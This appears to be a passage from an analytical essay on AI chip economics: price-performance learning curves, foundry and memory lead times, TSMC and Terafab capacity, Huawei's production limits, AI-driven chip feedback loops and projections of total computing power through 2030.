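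SemiWiki argues that prices deviate from the learning curve only temporarily. When memory was scarce from 2016 to 2018, its price rose above the curve, and SemiWiki says such a period normally leads to a similar period below it. If AI chips follow this pattern, their prices could fall very quickly once supply catches up, and a forecaster might mistake the fall for faster technical progress.

### Yearly releases and slower nodes

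AI chip designers now release new products about once a year, while foundries take longer to introduce each full node. TSMC began volume production at 3nm in late 2022 and at 2nm in late 2025, and it plans to start A14, the next full node, in 2028. Nvidia's H100, B200 and GB300 all use closely related versions of one process. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026), Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3nm, which TSMC first offered more than three years earlier.

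Most releases therefore have to improve without much help from the foundry. Designers can add dies and memory, use numbers with fewer bits and redesign the circuits. In NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally, who leads a research team of more than 300 people, says each new processor now requires new inventions, whereas earlier engineers could rely on the physics of shrinking transistors.

Designing a large chip takes several years, so a company that releases one every year needs several teams working on overlapping projects. Chipmakers also overlapped their projects when they moved to two-year nodes in the 1990s. Software cycles are much shorter. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes hardware performance as rising in yearly steps while programmers improve the software every day, including for chips already installed. Peak performance per dollar doesn't capture these software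 improvements.

AI may shorten the design stage. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, had found unnecessary bits to remove from a circuit for matrix multiplication. Google's engineers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. The same agent sped up an important piece of the software that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, a difference typical of improvements to one part of a large system.

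Chip design has a similar limit. Suppose a new AI chip takes 18 months to design, six months to first make and test, and another six to bring into volume production. If AI tools halve the design time, the whole project takes 21 months instead of 30. If they cut it to nothing, the project still takes a year, because the wafers have to go through the fab. AI could also find better designs in the same time. Engineers can test many ideas in simulation, and those they want to try in silicon don't need a full-sized die. Dally presented an experimental AI processor, designed by Nvidia's researchers with an automated generator, that measured 0.153 mm², about one five-thousandth of the area of a large AI die.

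### Chips sold by the rack

Nvidia also sells much of its hardware in larger units. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips and 36 ordinary processors, connected so they can work as one machine. Dally presented it as a "new unit of compute". If granularity theories apply to the units customers buy and install, AI hardware has become lumpier and should improve more slowly.

A rack draws about 120 kilowatts, compared with roughly one for a chip. Based on the line that Sweerts and colleagues fitted to energy technologies, this difference would lower the learning rate moderately, from 18.5% to 15.4%. After ten doublings of cumulative production, costs would be 19% of their starting level instead of 13%.

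Price-performance gains show no sign of slowing so far, since they were fastest when Blackwell took over the market. However, Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip module, so they exclude any extra cost of cabling, cooling and assembling the rack.

The mechanism also gives little reason to expect size alone to slow progress. Fabs still make and test the dies one at a time, and a technician can replace a faulty module without discarding the rack. The more serious problem is that engineers now have to design chips, connections, power supply and cooling together. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, this raises d, the number of components that each change affects, and a higher d slows improvement whatever the size of the product.

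A chip package is much smaller than a rack but lumpier in one respect, because Nvidia can't recover the dies and memory inside a B200 package that fails its final test. Those parts cost about $3,800. Epoch AI estimates that between 65% and 95% of packages pass, so the dies and memory for each working package cost between $4,000 (at 95%) and $5,850 (at 65%). Adding more dies and memory to a package makes each failure more expensive and may make failures more common.

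### Two forecasts for 2030

The choice of unit leads to very different forecasts for the end of 2030. Both forecasts below start from the end of 2025, when a dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second.

The first forecaster measures output in computation and assumes that it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, with a learning rate of 26%. Price-performance would then continue to grow by 49% a year and end 7.3 times as high. The ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval would give 4.7 and 12.6 times.

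The second forecaster expects progress only from new nodes. This forecaster assumes that designers find no better architectures, margins stay the same, memory gets no cheaper, and the cost per transistor stays flat. AI chips still move from 4nm to 3nm, then to the improved 2nm process, and then to A16. At the same power, transistors get about 18% faster in the first step, 18% in the second and 9% in the third. Together these steps raise price-performance by a factor of 1.5, or about 9% a year.

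| End of 2030 | Computation forecast | Node forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance (end of 2025 = 1) | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| Cost of computing power that cost $10 billion in 2025 | $1.4 billion | $6.6 billion |

By the end, the two forecasts differ by a factor of almost five, which is a large difference for companies planning very large purchases. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates past growth to a leading system with $200 billion of hardware in 2030. Under the second forecast, that money would buy about a fifth of the computing power it would buy under the first.

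The node forecast is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out all progress in design, which has produced most of the gains since 2012. The computation forecast is probably too high unless margins fall or designers find new improvements to replace those they have used up. It also depends on output growing at the same pace for five more years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the improvement by 2030 would be only 2.4-fold at the same learning rate.

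Evidence should arrive well before then. The computation forecast implies that price-performance will be 2.2 times its 2025 level by the end of 2027, while the node forecast allows for about 1.2 times that level from the move to 3nm. Rubin's performance and price will help show which forecast is more accurate, if analysts can also estimate what it costs Nvidia to make.

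## Forecasting the supply of AI chips

The number of fabs has little effect on price-performance, but it largely determines how many chips companies can buy. Once a better chip has been designed, every suitable fab can make it without repeating the design work. Making twice as many chips takes twice as much time on lithography machines and other tools, and if those tools are already busy, chipmakers have to install more.

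The fab from the earlier example, which starts 20,000 wafers a month, makes about 9 million working AI dies a year. That is enough for 4.5 million chips like the B200, which has two dies. If designers double the chip's performance, the fab ships twice as much computing power. But once the fab is full and its yields are high, shipping many more chips takes another fab, so the supply of chips is lumpy.

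### The supply chain and its lead times

An AI chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and a package, so the scarcest of the three limits output:

finished chips = min(good logic dies / dies per chip, memory stacks / stacks per chip, packages assembled)

Lithography machines matter one step earlier, because fabs need them to make both logic and memory.

Logic dies come from foundries, mostly TSMC. When an analyst asked about Terafab on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C. C. Wei replied that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full production. A fab that also needs a new process takes longer. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven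 years.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies beside the logic die. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. DRAM is also made in fabs, so a new memory plant probably takes about as long to build as a new logic fab. Memory makers can increase HBM supply sooner by switching existing lines from ordinary DRAM, but that leaves less memory for other products. Wei said in April that higher memory prices were already affecting sales of phones and PCs. HBM also uses some of TSMC's scarce capacity, because TSMC uses its 3nm process to make base dies for memory stacks.

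Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks through very fine wiring. By July, according to Wei, TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed competition from a rival packaging method. TSMC is developing a method that assembles chips on large panels. In April it was building a pilot line and expected production a couple of years later.

The best recent indication of the supply of lithography machines comes from ASML, which announced in July that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028, according to an analyst on a TSMC call. TSMC tries to avoid waiting by planning with its suppliers well in advance. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks in July but acknowledged on the October earnings call that tools were in short supply.

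| Source of extra output | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|
| Wafer started in an existing 2nm fab | 4 months |
| More EUV machines from an expanded ASML | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| New packaging method, from pilot line to production | 2 years |
| New memory fab | 2 to 3 years to build, plus ramp-up |
| New logic fab on an existing process | 3 to 5 years, including ramp-up |
| New logic process and the fabs to run it | 5 to 7 years |

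A company can order tools while builders are pouring concrete, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of these times. But a delay at one stage can leave the others idle. If a new fab raises the supply of logic dies by 50% but packaging plants can handle only 20% more, the supply of finished chips rises by 20%.

Chip designers also can't switch manufacturers quickly. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei estimated that a designer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced process and another one to two years to reach volume production. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Rapidus's difficulties also suggest that turning to a new supplier would take time.

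### Announced money and actual plants

TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plants and equipment in 2025. In January it forecast that it would spend $52–56 billion in 2026. It raised the forecast to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. To reach the bottom of the forecast range, it has to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, about 25% more than in any earlier quarter of the year.

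A forecaster can't convert this spending directly into a number of chips. TSMC planned to put 70 to 80% of the money into advanced processes, about 10% into specialty ones, and 10 to 20% into packaging, testing, mask-making and other things. Capacity is also getting more expensive. Huang said in January that the equipment and buildings for a given number of wafers cost substantially more at 2nm than at 3nm, and would cost more still at A14. If the cost of capacity per wafer rose 30%, spending 50% more would buy only about 15% more capacity.

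Announced totals are even less informative. TSMC's plans for Arizona began at $12 billion in May 2020 and reached $265 billion in July 2026. At a groundbreaking ceremony on 4 December, Wei announced another $100 billion for the US, which would bring the total to $365 billion. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026), formal statements from TSMC and the US government still give $265 billion, and TSMC has published no spending schedule. At its 2026 spending rate, TSMC would need almost six years to spend $365 billion, even if it built nothing elsewhere. The announced sum has grown thirtyfold since 2020, but only one Arizona fab has reached volume production.

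The plants themselves are at very different stages:

| Project | Progress by early December 2026 | Planned production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab (4nm) | In volume production | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Tainan, first new 3nm fab | Under construction | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab (3nm) | Building complete, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Tainan, second new 3nm fab | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
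| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, second fab (3nm) | Under construction | 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth phase | Ground broken on 4 December | No firm date |
| Terafab | Construction began in August 2026 | Uncertain |

TSMC has also started building a third fab in Arizona. 张 reports that the company is working on about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five. Wei said on the October call that TSMC will build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, so the figure of 20 seems to include some on which work has barely begun. It also includes packaging plants as well as fabs.

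The second Tainan fab is due only 15 to 20 months after its announcement, much sooner than Wei's two to three years would suggest. Tainan has experienced builders and an existing cluster of fabs, and TSMC had probably prepared much of the project before announcing it. The announcement date is therefore a poor starting point for measuring lead times. Neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the fab's capacity or cost, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

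The gap between planned and committed spending is especially large for Terafab, the Texas project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Its four possible phases could cost up to $119 billion, but the initial investment is $16.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. That is less than the $22.6 billion that TSMC has budgeted for one fab elsewhere in Texas. Jin (2026), in *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab*, reported the start of construction in August. By October the companies had reportedly begun ordering tools from ASML and others and planned to license Intel's 14A process (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít*, 2026).

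With a licence, Terafab doesn't have to develop its own process, but its engineers will still have to get the licensed one working in a new fab. If Wei's lead times apply, a fab begun in August 2026 will start production between August 2028 and August 2029 and reach full volume one to two years later. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) mentions a target of test chips in 2027, but test chips can come from a small prototype line, so they would be little guide to when the main plant will produce millions of chips.

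Terafab might also become extra capacity for TSMC. Wei said in October that the companies were discussing this, and that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used. A forecaster who adds Terafab's planned output to TSMC's could therefore count the same fab twice.

### How supply grows between new fabs

New fabs add capacity in large steps, but supply can also grow between openings. TSMC's 3nm revenue grew in 2026 before any of the new 3nm fabs opened. The process accounted for 28% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, when total company revenue was $33.7 billion, and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, when it was $46.7 billion. If wafers' share of total revenue stayed about the same, 3nm revenue rose by 63% in three quarters. Even if prices had risen by 15%, the number of wafers would have risen by about 42%. Some of that increase probably came from tools that TSMC had already installed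 but was still bringing to full output.

TSMC also converts 5nm tools to 3nm, which is faster than building a fab because the cleanroom and many of the machines are already there. But by Ishimaru's figures, a 3nm process uses almost twice as many EUV masks as a 5nm one. If EUV machines are the limiting tools, giving up 100 wafers at 5nm frees enough machine time for only about 54 at 3nm. Conversion also takes capacity from some AI chips to make others, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process related to 5nm and Rubin uses 3nm.

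Engineers can also get more out of the machines they have. Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's own fabs could raise productivity by 1 or 2%. For a base of a million wafers a year, that would mean 10,000 to 20,000 more without a new building. Higher yields can increase output much more on a new process.

The largest short-term gains in supply may come from giving AI chips a bigger share of the wafers. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew from 55% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 32% to 21%. These figures overstate AI's share because the category also includes ordinary processors and networking chips. AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculations in AI models, made up less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

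Several modest gains can add up. If a foundry starts 2% more wafers, raises its yield from 60% to 70% and increases AI's share of its wafers from 20% to 26%, the number of good AI dies rises by:

1.02 × (70/60) × (26/20) = 1.55

That is 55% more dies without a new fab. But none of these gains can continue indefinitely. Raising the yield from 70% to 100% would add only another 43%, and a foundry that already gave AI every wafer would have none left to reallocate. The calculation also leaves out the memory and packaging that the extra dies need.

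### If demand jumped today

The response to a sudden jump in demand in December 2026 would depend on how long customers could wait:

| By the end of | What could respond |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Higher yields and productivity, converted lines, wafers diverted from phones and PCs |
| 2028 | More tools in existing buildings, fabs that TSMC can finish early, more packaging capacity |
| 2031 | Fabs begun in response to the jump, most of them at full production |

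New fabs will also open in 2027, but TSMC decided to build them before the jump. The company expects the annual capacity of its 2nm family to more than double that year, for example. If a forecast already includes those wafers, adding them as extra supply would count them twice. Even diverted wafers take time, because a 2nm wafer spends 120 days in the fab. It has to start by early September to leave the fab by the end of the year, and it still needs packaging after that.

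TSMC could increase supply by 2028 by speeding up plants already under construction, as it did when it moved production at its second Arizona fab forward to 2027. But completely new capacity would probably contribute little by then. In January 2026, Wei expected that year's spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with the main effect in 2028 and 2029. If the same lags apply to money that TSMC adds in 2027, most of the extra chips will arrive in 2029 and 2030.

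By 2031, almost every part of the chain could have expanded. By Wei's estimates, a new fab begun now would reach full production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Some would take longer, such as TSMC's proposed Texas fab, which would not start production until 2031. A new process that engineers began developing now would be ready between the end of 2031 and the end of 2033.

This timeline assumes that TSMC believes the demand is real and starts building immediately. Wei told analysts in July that customers' forecasts are honest but don't add up to the true total. If three AI companies each expect to win half of a market, together they will ask for 50% more chips than the market needs. TSMC also sends teams to check that American data centres are under construction and will have enough power, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

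Such caution delays expansion, but it is understandable. If demand fell after TSMC had begun a fab, the company could cancel some tools but would still have paid for the building. Because fabs take years to build, those that companies start in response to a shortage in 2026 will open in 2028 or later whether or not the shortage lasts, and supply could then grow quickly just as demand slows.

### Huawei's production limits

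Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has designs and electricity but can't make enough chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, so a power shortage doesn't explain the difference.

Memory is the tightest limit at present. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. But Nvidia also gets more computation from each gigabyte of memory, and this advantage grows from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total computing power:

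| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Nvidia's advantage in computation per gigabyte | about 3 | 9 |
| Nvidia's advantage in total computing power | about 220 | about 100 |

A forecast based only on memory would show Huawei catching up almost sevenfold in two years, but Huawei only halves the gap in computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China makes for it in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

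These estimates roughly agree with *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. It calculates that Huawei couldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many AI chips. Imports would increase China's supply much faster than new plants would. CFR estimates that if the US allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026, they would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

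Huawei's case also complicates the idea that plants determine only the number of chips, because the tools inside them affect the chips' quality. Export controls keep its manufacturers from buying EUV machines, so they are stuck on 5 to 7nm-class processes, which limits the performance of each chip. Building more fabs of the same kind wouldn't raise that limit. Huawei plans to get around it by stacking layers of logic, but according to Epoch AI, its first AI chips to use the method won't arrive until 2030.

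Software is also an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, which gives developers a reason to prefer Western chips. Better software would help China get more from the chips it has, and programmers can improve it without waiting for a fab.

### Feedback through chip technology and chip production

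The difference between better chips and more chips also matters for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems write better AI software. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips, which provide more computing power for designing the next ones. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots make more chips, including by building the necessary factories and machines.

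The software loop has the shortest delay and the production loop the longest. A new chip design can go into an existing fab, so the technology loop involves no construction delay. Testing and manufacturing still take about a year, as in the earlier example, even if AI makes design instant. The new design also improves only the chips that fabs make from then on. This limitation matters less when supply is growing quickly. If the total computing power ever sold grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it at any time was sold within the past year.

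In the production loop, the delay is the three to five years that a new fab needs. If each round doubles capacity and the next round can't start until the new capacity is running, then with a delay of L years:

annual growth factor = 2^(1/L)

Capacity doubles every year if the delay is one year, but grows by only 19% a year if the delay is four years. Suppose construction takes two and a half of those four years and ramp-up takes one and a half. If robots halved the construction time, growth would rise only to 29% a year, because the ramp-up would take as long as before. The loop becomes fast only if AI shortens nearly every step, including the delivery of tools.

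Chip supply can grow faster than this formula predicts, because companies don't wait for one fab to open before they start the next. TSMC can build 20 at once with money from its customers. The formula applies only when growth depends on feedback, meaning that the AI systems and robots that build the second round of fabs need chips from the first.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that growth driven by all three loops would start more gradually than growth from software alone but could eventually become very fast. Fab construction gives some reason to doubt this, since the best builders have shortened it by only months in a quarter of a century. But those builders relied on a limited supply of human workers, and AI systems that could do most of the work would remove that limit. Most of the fabs that could take part in such a loop in the next few years are already planned.

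### Projections of total computing power

Most published projections extend a growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for example, extrapolates the size of the largest AI systems to about two million chips in 2030. Leaving out fabs matters little for a single system, because the fab in the earlier example could make two million two-die chips in a little over five months. It matters much more for the industry as a whole, since every company shares the same few fabs.

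Epoch AI found that the computing power sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, which can also serve as a projection. If performance per chip keeps growing by 60% a year, the number of chips sold per quarter has to grow by 56% a year to meet that projection (2.5/1.6 = 1.56), or more than ninefold over five years. A trend line for total computing power doesn't show this, because it combines gains in performance per chip with growth in the number of chips.

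Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, treats chip improvement and production growth separately. It assumes that chips improve by 35% a year and production grows by 65%, so total computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year. If production grew by only 30%, the total would grow about 1.76-fold a year, and after three years there would be about half as much new computing power as in the forecast.

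Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) model more of the supply chain in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, including packaging and memory capacity. They estimate that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The range is wide partly because people knew little in 2024 about the plants that would open by 2030. The model still represents expansion as annual growth rather than as a list of plants with opening dates.

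TSMC, which knows which plants it is building, said in January 2026 that it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a percentage in the mid to high fifties each year from 2024 to 2029. By July, Wei said the outlook was even stronger. At 57% a year, revenue would grow 9.5-fold in five years. This annual rate is close to the 56% growth in chips that Epoch AI's trend requires, but revenue can also grow because prices rise. If TSMC charged 10% more for AI wafers each year, the number of wafers would grow only about sixfold. The number of finished chips would also depend on yields and the amount of silicon per chip.

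A smooth projection can badly overestimate how much supply will respond within a year or two, when the number of fabs is nearly fixed. A list of plants is more useful over that period but soon becomes incomplete. For example, an outsider's list in September 2026 would have left out the second Tainan fab, which is due to start production less than two years later.
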